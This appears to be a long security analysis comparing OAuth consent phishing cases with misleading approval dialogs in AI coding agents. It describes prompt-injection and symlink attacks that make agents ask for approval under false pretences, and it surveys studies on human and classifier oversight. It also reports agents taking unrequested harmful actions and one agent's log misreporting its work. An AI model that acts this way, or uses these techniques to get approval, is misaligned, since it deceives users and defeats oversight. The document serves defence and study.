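Someone who realises they have accepted a malicious application may well change their password, but this may not end the application's access, because it holds a token and never had the password. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* warns that neither a password reset nor multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, is effective against this attack. The user or an administrator has to revoke the grant. Until then, the application can keep working even when the user has signed out.

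When a user changes their password, Google cancels tokens for certain products, including those that let an application read the user's mail (*Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*). When Google introduced this for organisations, it began with mail permissions only and exempted Apps Script, its tool for automating work in Google's office programs, to avoid disrupting them (*Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, 2016). A user who changes a password therefore can't assume that every application has lost access.

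### The Google Docs worm

In May 2017, Gmail users received emails that looked like invitations from their contacts to open a Google document. Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017) explains that the link led to an attacker's application, which asked for access to the user's account, supposedly to open the document. If the user agreed, the application sent the same email to the user's contacts, so the attack spread by itself.

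The attacker had registered the application with Google under the name "Google Docs", according to Gizmodo's *Everything You Need to Know*, and the sign-in pages were Google's own. CU Times' *Google Docs Phished Under OAuth* (2017) reports that the application asked for permission to read and write the victim's email. That request was a clue, because the real Google Docs presumably wouldn't need permission to read a user's mail before opening a document. But users needed to know something about how Google's services work together to notice it.

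Google stopped the campaign within about an hour and said it affected fewer than 0.1% of users. Threatpost wrote that Google had said up to a million people were victims, but that upper limit seems to have been calculated from the percentage and the billion active Gmail users Google had reported earlier.

The attack did much less harm than the application's permissions apparently allowed. In a statement reproduced by Fordham University (2017), Google said the campaign had used contact information and exposed no other data. If CU Times is right about the permissions, a different attacker could have used that hour to copy people's mail.

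A week later, Google tightened its registration process. Agarwal (2017), in *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users*, repeated Google's rule that applications must not mislead users and should have unique names. Google (2017) said it would check for misleading identities and review some web applications by hand, usually within three to seven business days. Until the review was complete, users would see an error message instead of the consent screen.

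In July, Google replaced the error message with a warning that the application was unverified, partly so that developers could test new applications without waiting for verification. Google's *New security protections to reduce risk* (2017) presents this as an additional protection, but the error had stopped users, whereas they could get past the warning by typing "continue" (eWeek, *Google Strengthens Protections Against Unverified Web Apps*). Google gave no figures for how many users turned back, so it's hard to judge how much protection the warning provided.

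### When the publisher is verified

Microsoft's badge addresses the weakness that the worm exploited, which is that a name and logo mean little if anybody can register them. Microsoft considers the most powerful measure against malicious applications to be knowing who published them and being able to hold the publisher accountable.

In December 2022, Microsoft learned that attackers had obtained its verified publisher badge by impersonating legitimate businesses when they joined its partner programme. Microsoft (2023) reports that they added the badge to malicious applications and used these to steal email, mainly from customers in the UK and Ireland. Microsoft disabled the applications, notified the customers whose users had consented and improved its vetting, though it didn't explain how. Proofpoint, which had reported the campaign, advised organisations not to trust an application because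 of its badge alone. Redmondmag's *Consent Phishing Attack Passed Microsoft Verified Publisher Checks* (2023) reports that Proofpoint had argued this since May 2021.

Verification still makes an attacker do more than type a famous name into a form, but an attacker who passes has a more convincing consent screen than before.

### CoPhish and the limits on user consent

Microsoft has also reduced what users can approve by themselves. In 2020, it gave organisations a setting that stops users from approving unverified outside applications. It now sends some risky requests to an administrator by default. In July 2025, it introduced a default policy that requires an administrator's approval before an application can access users' files and sites.

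Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) examined what these limits still allowed. The researchers used Copilot Studio, a Microsoft service for building chatbots, which Microsoft calls agents. The attacker builds the agent and decides what it does, so the attack didn't involve prompt injection.

The user opens a link to a real Microsoft address and finds a page that resembles Microsoft's own Copilot. Its "Login" button leads to a consent screen for the attacker's application. If the user accepts and finishes signing in, the Copilot Studio agent behind the page receives the user's token and forwards it to the attacker. Microsoft's servers send the token, so the theft doesn't appear in the user's own web traffic. The consent screen is ordinary, but Copilot Studio gives the attacker a trustworthy address for leading users to it and a convenient way to collect their tokens.

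Datadog demonstrated the technique in two situations and didn't report any victims. In one, an attacker who already controlled an account in an organisation registered an application there and targeted a colleague. Under the July policy, users could still let internal applications read and send their mail and chats, change their calendars and open their OneNote notebooks. Microsoft had announced another change for late October 2025, after which Datadog expected users to be able to grant only the OneNote permission.

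In the other case, the target was an administrator who manages applications. The policy doesn't apply to these administrators, so an outside attacker could ask for any permission a user can delegate, including access to files. The administrator could then grant it without a further warning. Microsoft acknowledged the technique but classed it as social engineering, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*. That description is fair, but consent policies exist largely to protect people from social engineering.

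Sending a request to an administrator seems likely to help in general, since administrators should know more about permissions than users do and aren't in the middle of trying to open a document. But they see the same unvalidated application name and logo that users see. Microsoft's *Manage consent to applications and evaluate consent requests* advises them to beware of applications that imitate others and to refuse any permission they don't understand. An administrator's mistake can also do more harm than a user's, because an administrator can accept an application on behalf of everyone in the organisation.

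An organisation could avoid the problem by turning off user consent for all applications. Microsoft calls this drastic and recommends against it because it would severely impair people's work.

Neither Microsoft nor Datadog gives figures for attacks before and after the newer limits, but there is some indirect evidence that the limits help. Datadog says these attacks have become more difficult, and Push Security, which sells browser security software, says the same about malicious outside applications in Microsoft's cloud. Push Security also found attackers using a method that didn't need an outside application.

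### ConsentFix and the pasted code

*ConsentFix* (Jennings, 2025) describes a real campaign that targeted several of Push Security's customers. Google searches led victims to websites, most of them legitimate sites that the attackers had compromised. A fake human-verification check prompted visitors for an email address, and the attack continued only if the address belonged to an organisation on the attackers' list.

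The page then told the victim to sign in, which opened Microsoft's real sign-in page. Someone who was already signed in only had to select their account. Microsoft then sent the browser to an address on the victim's own computer, and that address contained an authorization code. The attackers' page told the victim to paste the address into the page, supposedly to complete the check.

The code was for Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line program for managing its cloud services. Users could extract any secret stored in a program on their computers, so Microsoft doesn't require a secret when it exchanges the code for a token. Pasting the address therefore gave the attackers everything they needed to get a token for the victim's account.

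On a deceptive consent screen, a malicious application asks for access under a false name. ConsentFix instead used a genuine Microsoft application, and in Jennings's account the victim never sees a list of permissions. The attackers deceived victims on their own page, by giving a false reason for pasting the address. The attack is more like tricking someone into reading out a one-time passcode than like the Google worm. NVISO, another security company, describes it as phishing for an authorization code.

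Publisher verification doesn't help here, because it would only confirm that Azure CLI comes from Microsoft. Jennings says that organisations can't block or delete such built-in applications, and that many of the controls on outside applications don't apply to them. Passkeys protect against fake sign-in pages, but the victim signs in on the real one. Hardt requires authorization codes to expire quickly and work only once, but that matters little when the victim hands over a new code immediately. The standard lists copying and pasting as one way for a desktop program to receive the provider's response, so asking the victim to do this isn't absurd.

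Push Security says it blocked the attack before its customers could interact with it. It doesn't estimate how many people elsewhere fell for it.

### Limiting the damage after someone accepts

Narrow permissions still protect a user who has accepted a malicious application, because the servers enforce them. If Ana only lets an application read her calendar, it can't send mail from her account, whatever its developer told her. Hardt says that applications should request the minimum they need, and that providers may grant less than an application requests. But narrow permissions wouldn't have stopped the Google worm from spreading, since it needed little more than a list of contacts and a way to send mail, which the legitimate county fair app also needs.

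Revocation worked well against the worm because Google cancelled all the access the attacker had gained without users having to do anything. Microsoft can also disable a malicious application for all its customers at once. Microsoft's *Protect against consent phishing* notes that the application then can't get new tokens, but its existing access tokens remain valid until they expire. No provider can take back mail that an attacker has already copied.

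If the provider hasn't noticed the attack, someone else has to find the grant. Microsoft recommends a weekly review for organisations with many users and applications. It also says a grant can take between 30 minutes and 24 hours to appear in the audit log. A campaign as fast as the Google worm could be over before an administrator could see its grants in the log.

### Comparing consent screens with agent dialogs

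The two kinds of prompt differ in who writes them and in how much an answer covers.

| | OAuth consent screen | Agent's approval dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the details | The provider, from the actual request | The harness, the model or both |
| What the request can contain | Permissions from a fixed list | Any command, edit or click |
| What "yes" covers | Everything within the permissions until the grant ends | One action, or a category of later ones |
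| What enforces the limits | The servers that hold the data | The harness, and a sandbox if there is one |
| Who is asking | An outside developer | An agent the person already uses |

Agent developers could copy the way OAuth providers produce the list of permissions. Checkmarx falsified the one-line description in Claude Code's dialog through the model, but a malicious developer can't rewrite Microsoft's list in the same way. Prewritten descriptions are practical for OAuth because the set of permissions is fixed. Someone can describe "send mail as you" once, and the description will be correct for every application that asks. Nobody can write descriptions in advance for every possible shell command, but a harness could use them for tools that have only a few functions, such as deleting a calendar event.

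A fixed vocabulary also has a drawback, because its terms are broad. Permission to send mail covers any message to anybody, while an agent's dialog can show a specific message and its recipient. A well-designed agent dialog could therefore be more informative than a consent screen when approving a single action. The agent prompts most similar to consent screens are those for trusting a folder or installing an MCP server, where people also have to accept future actions that they can't inspect.

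OAuth consent phishing should lower expectations of how well accurate dialogs protect people. The worm's victims were on a real Google page, but the application's name and its reason for asking were false. Even if a harness displayed every command perfectly, an attacker could still plant a convincing reason to approve a bad one. Ana might find this reason harder to doubt than a stranger's email, because it would come from her own agent during a task she had given it. Publisher verification offers little protection here because it identifies the company that made the agent, which she already knows, and not whose instructions the agent is following.

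Limits that still apply after a user mistakenly approves a request transfer to agents much better. An agent that works with online accounts often uses OAuth tokens, so narrow permissions apply to it directly. For example, the read-only mailbox access that OWASP suggests would stay read-only even if the user approved a malicious request. For shell commands, the nearest equivalent is a sandbox.

Employers can also forbid the most serious actions in advance or require an administrator to approve them, as Microsoft does with access to files. But ConsentFix got around Microsoft's controls by using one of Microsoft's own applications, much as SymJack got around the checks on editing tools.

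Revocation is harder to apply to AI agents. Google could shut down the worm because every copy depended on tokens that Google had issued to one registered application. An instruction planted in an issue report doesn't depend on a registered application that the vendor could disable. Ana can prevent later actions by withdrawing a standing approval from her agent, but a command she has already approved may finish on her machine within seconds.

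## Whether a misleading approval dialog is a security flaw

When researchers reported these attacks, several vendors said their products had no security flaw because a person had approved the action. Other vendors fixed similar behaviour and published a warning about it. The vendors disagree mainly about how much an approval proves.

### The case for the vendors

Anthropic explained its position most fully in a reply that Wiz published. Anthropic said the attack was outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit.

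Anthropic had given Checkmarx a similar answer in 2025. It said that users are responsible for reading permission prompts carefully, "including scrolling up to see the entire prompt", but that it would like to hear of any way to run a command without consent.

Anthropic does treat links as a security problem when nobody has approved the action. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records one way around users' file restrictions, and Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* covers a flaw that let a sandboxed program make Claude Code write outside the project by creating a link. Both flaws have public advisories.

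Microsoft reasoned similarly about Copilot Chat. In the reply that Checkmarx reproduces, it said that the attack needed several unusual steps from the user and didn't work reliably, and that the product displayed warnings. It also assumes that people review and trust the code they choose to run. Microsoft's position was fairly easy to defend, since the injected formatting appeared only after the user had answered. It passed the finding to its engineers as a possible improvement.

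Adversa AI reports that Google classed SymJack as an attack users carry out on themselves, because they download the project and approve the command. It says OpenAI's reporting programme called the attack theoretical and closed the report as a false positive, also citing the user's approval.

There are good reasons for these rulings. An attacker can talk people into approving almost anything, and no vendor can patch that. Even an accurate dialog does little to protect a user who was going to run the stranger's project anyway. Vendors also need a test that their staff can apply consistently. They can usually establish whether an action ran without permission, but whether a dialog misled someone depends on the reader and on what the model happened to write. Checkmarx disagrees with Anthropic's policy but calls the company's explanations consistent and clear.

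### What the researchers ask for

Wiz replies that people can't make a meaningful decision if the dialog names one file and the agent changes another. It calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty".

Adversa AI says that informed consent requires both an accurate description of the action and enough context to judge whether it is safe. Vendors can do a lot to make dialogs accurate, but no dialog can give every user enough context to judge every command. If missing context counted as a security flaw, almost every approval dialog would have one.

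The researchers' argument is strongest when the dialog omits or misstates a specific fact that the harness could have shown and that would have changed the user's answer.

### A command above the window

The vendors' argument holds up reasonably well for Checkmarx's padding attack, because the harmful command was in the dialog and a user who scrolled up far enough could have read it and refused. But the attacker decides how far the user has to scroll, which weakens the argument because Anthropic controls whether the dialog allows this.

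This seems to be a weakness in the design rather than a broken security boundary, but it still needs fixing. Anthropic has since adopted a stricter rule in one part of Claude Code. According to its changelog for 30 October 2026, users can no longer approve an action from the "Recently blocked" list if they can't read it in full, including when the terminal window is too short to show it. Anthropic now prevents the approval there, rather than telling users to scroll up, but the entry covers only that list, not the ordinary approval dialog.

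### A destination displayed nowhere

Careful reading doesn't help against GhostApproval and SymJack, because the dialog doesn't show the real destination. The user would have to look up the path in a terminal to find it. The vendors' case therefore depends almost entirely on the user's earlier decision to trust the folder.

A user's decision to trust a project is weak evidence that they consent to changes outside it. They might trust the project enough to let an agent edit everything in it and still expect their login keys, stored in another folder, to stay unchanged.

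A dispute from November 2026 tests this point. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that the approval dialog in Claude Code's VS Code extension showed a symbolic link's path but not its destination. In the test, the agent asked to write a file in a folder called "helpdocs", which was a link to a folder outside the project. Claude Code's terminal version shows the real destination, but the researcher says that version 2.1.322 of the extension still doesn't. The extension has more than 30 million installations.

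Anthropic closed this report too. It reportedly said that the dialog is a sufficient safeguard and that the details in it aren't part of the security control. The researcher asked why Claude Code requests approval to follow a link if trusting a folder already covers wherever its links lead. The researcher also pointed out that a folder can change after someone trusts it, for example when an attacker takes over a colleague's account and adds a link to a shared project.

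Song's account relies on two security news sites, so Anthropic's wording may have been different. If the account is accurate, this reply is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reply to Checkmarx. Anthropic can't reasonably hold users responsible for reading every detail of a prompt while treating the accuracy of those details as outside the security control.

### The rulings

The table gives each vendor's decision. A CVE is a numbered public record of a security flaw. Anthropic's reporting programme used the label "informative" for reports it closed without accepting a vulnerability.

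| Product | Report | Ruling | Repair | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lies-in-the-Loop, August 2025 | Informative, outside the threat model | None reported | None reported |
| Copilot Chat | Lies-in-the-Loop, October 2025 | Not a vulnerability | Closed without one, 4 November 2025 | None reported |
| Claude Code | GhostApproval, February 2026 | Informative, outside the threat model | Date disputed; versions from 2.1.173 warn | None reported |
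| Amazon Q Developer | GhostApproval, March 2026 | Accepted | Language server 1.69.0, 27 May 2026 | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Cursor | GhostApproval, February 2026 | Accepted | Version 3.0 | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | GhostApproval, February 2026 | Accepted | 22 May 2026 | Pending on 8 July |
| Augment | GhostApproval, February 2026 | Receipt acknowledged | None by 8 July | None reported |
| Windsurf | GhostApproval, March 2026 | Receipt acknowledged | None by 8 July | None reported |
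| Claude Code | SymJack, 2026 | Out of scope | Partial, version 2.1.129 | None reported |
| Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | SymJack, 2026 | Declined | None reported | None reported |
| Cursor CLI | SymJack, 2026 | Duplicate | None reported | None reported |
| Codex CLI | SymJack, 2026 | False positive | None reported | None reported |
| Copilot CLI and Grok Build | SymJack, 2026 | No answer by 27 May | None reported | None reported |
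| Claude Code extension for VS Code | Link path in dialog, November 2026 | Informative | None as of version 2.1.322 | None reported |

Wiz emphasises that most of the vendors it contacted, including AWS, Cursor and Google, treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it. Their fixes are only limited evidence against Anthropic's position, because Amazon Q changed the file before the user had any choice and so would presumably have failed Anthropic's test as well. Cursor's public record also describes a write without approval. Google's fix to Antigravity is the clearest case of a vendor accepting that a dialog the user had approved was at fault, but Google declined the SymJack report.

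Cursor called the SymJack report a duplicate because somebody else had already reported a problem with links, but it acknowledged SymJack as another way to exploit that problem. Adversa AI's SymJack attack worked on a version of Cursor's terminal agent dated 20 May, about seven weeks after Cursor 3.0 came out, so the repair in the editor hadn't protected people who used the terminal agent. Similarly, the repair in Claude Code's terminal version reportedly didn't reach its extension.

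### When Claude Code began to warn about links

Anthropic told Wiz in July 2026 that it had added a link warning to the dialog for editing and writing files in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Anthropic attributed the change to its own internal review. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Adversa AI saw warnings appear between versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129, and claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.129* dates version 2.1.129 to 6 May.

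Anthropic's account may differ from Adversa AI's because they concern different tools. Anthropic was describing the dialog for the editing tools, while SymJack used a shell command to copy a file. The dialog for the editing tools could have warned about links in February even if the one for shell copies didn't until May.

This doesn't resolve the conflict with Wiz. The dialog in Wiz's screenshot looks like a request from an editing tool and contains no warning.

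The type of file might account for part of that difference. In Adversa AI's comparison, the warnings depended on where the link led. According to AI-Pulse's *Claude Code v2.1.160* (2026), a version from June added an approval prompt before changes to shell start-up files. One of Wiz's links led to such a file. But another led to Claude Code's own settings, and Anthropic's statement didn't limit the February warning to particular files.

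The published accounts don't settle the matter. Someone could test it by running Wiz's project on versions 2.1.31, 2.1.32 and 2.1.42 with links to each kind of file.

### One record for two Cursor findings

Wiz lists its Cursor finding as CVE-2026-50549. Ravia (2026), in *DuneSlide*, gives the same number for a flaw that the security company Cato Networks found. Cato reported that flaw on 19 February, eight days before Wiz reported its finding.

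Cato's attack works because Cursor fails to resolve a symbolic link and then writes without asking anyone. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) gives the same example as Cato, in which the agent overwrites the program that runs Cursor's sandbox. It rates the flaw as needing no user interaction, but in Wiz's test the user clicked "Accept".

The record therefore fits Cato's finding much better. Cursor may have put both reports under one number because both involved links and version 3.0 fixed both, but the record contains no discoverer's name and no mention of a misleading dialog. People who look it up will learn that Cursor could write without asking, but they won't learn that its approval request could name the wrong file.

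The repair dates differ too. Ravia says that Cursor released version 3.0 on 2 April and confirmed on 1 June that it contained the link repair. Wiz dates the repair to 5 June, the day Ravia says the flaw received its number. MITRE published the record on 25 June, twelve weeks after the repair became available by Ravia's dates.

Cursor had also rejected Cato's report at first, because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers. It reopened the case three days later, after Cato contacted Cursor's security team directly, and the flaw was eventually rated critical. A vendor's first ruling can therefore reflect how it sorts reports more than how serious the flaw is.

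### What the classification changes

Many companies pay bounties for reports of security flaws, but usually only if the reports fall within their programme's rules. Adversa AI says that Anthropic's programme excludes links used to bypass permission prompts. It thinks this exclusion was meant for shortcuts that developers set up themselves, not for links that an attacker adds to a project, but it considers both readings defensible. The researcher in the November dispute said that the public rules contained no such exclusion. Researchers have less reason to look for misleading dialogs if they expect Anthropic to reject their reports.

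A CVE record lists the affected versions, so an employer can search for computers that still run them. AWS also published a security bulletin with instructions for getting the fix. Claude Code's users received much less information about the change Adversa AI observed. The release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.129* list 27 changes, none of which mentions links or what the approval dialog displays. Someone who had turned off automatic updates couldn't have learned from the notes that the older dialog might hide a file's destination.

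Accepting a report also puts pressure on a vendor to finish a fix, since researchers commonly publish after a set period. After Wiz reported GhostApproval, AWS took 83 days to release a fix and Google took 85. Anthropic closed its report after one day, so it had no fix to deliver.

A vendor can acknowledge a report and still leave its users exposed. When Wiz published its findings, neither Augment nor Windsurf's developer had released a fix, although Augment had known about the unapproved writes for 144 days and Windsurf's developer had received its report 128 days earlier. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) advised people not to use either product on projects they didn't trust. Claude Code's vendor had rejected the report, but Claude Code's users could at least update to a version with a warning.

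A vendor can improve a dialog without conceding that the old one had a security flaw. Anthropic could have stood by its ruling on SymJack and still mentioned the new warnings in the release notes, so that people with older versions knew what their dialogs left out.

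## How well people and automated reviewers catch bad actions

A person may approve a harmful action because they didn't read the dialog, didn't understand it, or were misled by a dialog that was false or left out the fact that mattered. Reading the dialog or getting a plainer explanation of shell commands can help with the first two problems, but not if the dialog leaves out the decisive fact, as in GhostApproval.

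Several recent studies measured how often people supervising agents miss problems. None of the studies below reproduces Checkmarx's forged dialogs under controlled conditions, so much of the evidence concerns people who could have spotted the problem from what they were shown.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment, a study of 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Anthropic sells the product it tested. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval dialog showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

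About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more dialogs. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 dialogs may have been the fastest to click through them from the start.

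The testers also had less to lose than Ana would, because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic's data from real use is more ambiguous. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests, but most of those requests are probably safe, and somebody who read every word might approve nearly as many. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests, but they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

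Many users set up their agents to show fewer approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. These rules often covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, found automatic approval in 80 of them. Some of these users knowingly accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

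People often ignored permission screens before there were AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions shown when they installed an application. It also cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt, which found that the effectiveness of a security warning depends strongly on its design. Better design can therefore reduce some of this inattention.

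### Reading without understanding

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent to write short functions. Some of the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the requirements, inspect the code and run their own tests. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

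In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Python beginners fixed about 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

These were programming mistakes that no attacker had tried to hide. Still, the participants had much more information than an approval dialog usually shows, and they spent several minutes on each task. A developer who has to judge an unfamiliar command in a few seconds will probably do worse.

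Sometimes users can read a command but can't tell what it will do. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the dialog showed a command, such as one that runs a project's set-up script, but not what it would do to the user's files.

People can miss bad actions even when approval requests describe them in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. Every dialog described the action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount. The 34 participants who had to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones.

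It's hard to say how many of the other approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have thought this was a good idea. Yan's study had no attacker, but it shows that people readily approve an action nobody requested if it seems helpful. An attacker can exploit this by choosing an action that seems helpful, or by giving a reason that makes it seem so.

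### When the decisive fact is missing

Hossain and colleagues come closest to testing a dialog that is accurate but incomplete. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the file name is unremarkable, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices.

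The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different kind of dialog. Each person judged six harmful actions and six harmless ones.

| What the dialog showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
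| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing the exact arguments helped only to a limited extent, because in two thirds of the harmful cases the evidence was in earlier steps. Adding those steps reduced bad approvals further. Arranging them around the consequence seemed to help again, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not preregister it.

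Even when participants were shown the consequence, they approved about a quarter of the harmful actions. They had also come to the study to review requests, whereas developers answer dialogs while trying to finish other work. Stating the consequence is therefore necessary, but many people will still approve harmful actions.

An agent's false statement can mislead people even when there is no attacker. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with side dishes. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. Unlike in SymJack, the correct information was on the same screen.

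### Warnings and clearer displays

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings help people notice that an attacker has taken control of their agent. The 303 participants did tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual.

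Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people but lists 183, 60 and 60 beside the results, so the exact differences between the warnings may not be reliable. The study measured what people noticed, not whether they refused an action. A real product would also have to detect suspicious output before it could show the alert.

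An interruption may not help for long, perhaps because people become careful after a failure and soon relax. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the agent sometimes produced code that visibly failed its checks. After such a failure, participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small.

A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that human supervision helped agents avoid manipulative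 website designs, but it narrowed the supervisors' attention and increased their mental workload.

Watching an agent under attack doesn't seem to teach people much. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), participants remained about as willing to delegate tasks after watching agents face privacy and security attacks. They may not have realised they had seen any attacks.

### How a classifier approves actions

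People tire of approval dialogs, so vendors have begun to let a second model answer most of them. Anthropic calls this auto mode in Claude Code and made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans starting 14 August 2026.

When the agent proposes a tool call, Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules. It sets aside any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, which would let commands skip the classifier. The classifier then checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it finds no problem, the action runs without a dialog. If it blocks the action, the agent usually tries a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

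Anthropic gives the classifier the text of the command and facts about the environment, such as whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command could discard unsaved work. The classifier checks the action against the user's request. Separate software scans web pages, files and tool output for planted instructions, and adds a warning before the agent reads them. Anthropic doesn't say in its August report whether the classifier reads the agent's explanation of an action, which an attacker could falsify.

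In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while they stopped only six that it allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have been only slightly safer than using the classifier alone. But Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Without that figure, it's hard to judge how useful the classifier is, because one that blocked every command would score 100% on this test.

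The commands in that experiment were also "clearly dangerous" and fully visible. When a dialog is forged, whether people or classifiers catch more depends on how it was forged. Padding pushes a command out of a person's view, but a classifier that receives the whole tool call can still read it. A link with a misleading name could fool both, unless the harness looks up the target and shows it to them. The attacker can also write text meant to persuade the classifier, as Checkmarx warned about guardrails in general.

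Outside tests, including one that Weng cites, have found that Claude Code's classifier can miss harmful actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the first announcement of the feature, says this may happen when the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier knows too little about the environment. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier in 2026, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more context, which suggests that missing facts are a problem for models as well as people.

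Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it. Results from OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that a reviewer can help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, compared with 5.83% when Codex reviewed actions automatically.

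A reviewer that only passes risky actions to a person doesn't prevent the person's mistakes. In one group of Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. The model cut the number of dialogs by almost half but didn't make people any better at answering the rest. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a similar result for agents that operate computers, in which the method of supervision affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them.

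### What Anthropic's session comparison measures

Anthropic found that, in real use, 6.3% of manually approved Claude Code sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

These percentages come only from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, on accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Anthropic counted scores of 7 or higher as serious harm, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. The gap between the two modes appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

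The result favours auto mode but doesn't establish how much of the difference auto mode caused. Users had to opt in at the time, and those who did may have had different habits or work. The harmful share could also be lower, even if the classifier had prevented nothing, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because those sessions ran longer. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or how often people agreed with the model's grades.

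The comparison also doesn't measure resistance to forged dialogs, because Anthropic didn't record whether a dialog had misdescribed the action or whether an attacker was involved. Most of the harm may have come from agents that misunderstood their task but whose dialogs accurately showed what they were about to do. Measuring that resistance would require showing two similar groups of people the same harmful action, one group with an accurate dialog and the other with a forged one.

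### Limiting damage without judging the request

A sandbox can restrict an action's access to files and the network without any assessment of whether the action is a good idea, and its limits apply no matter who approved the action. Suppose Ana approves a command that secretly copies her login keys to a stranger's server. The theft fails if the sandbox blocks the command from reading her key folder or using the network. Weng notes that the major operating systems already have tools for this, such as Landlock on Linux and AppContainer on Windows.

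| Situation | Person | Classifier | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding hides the command | Has to scroll to find it | Can read the whole command | Applies the same limits |
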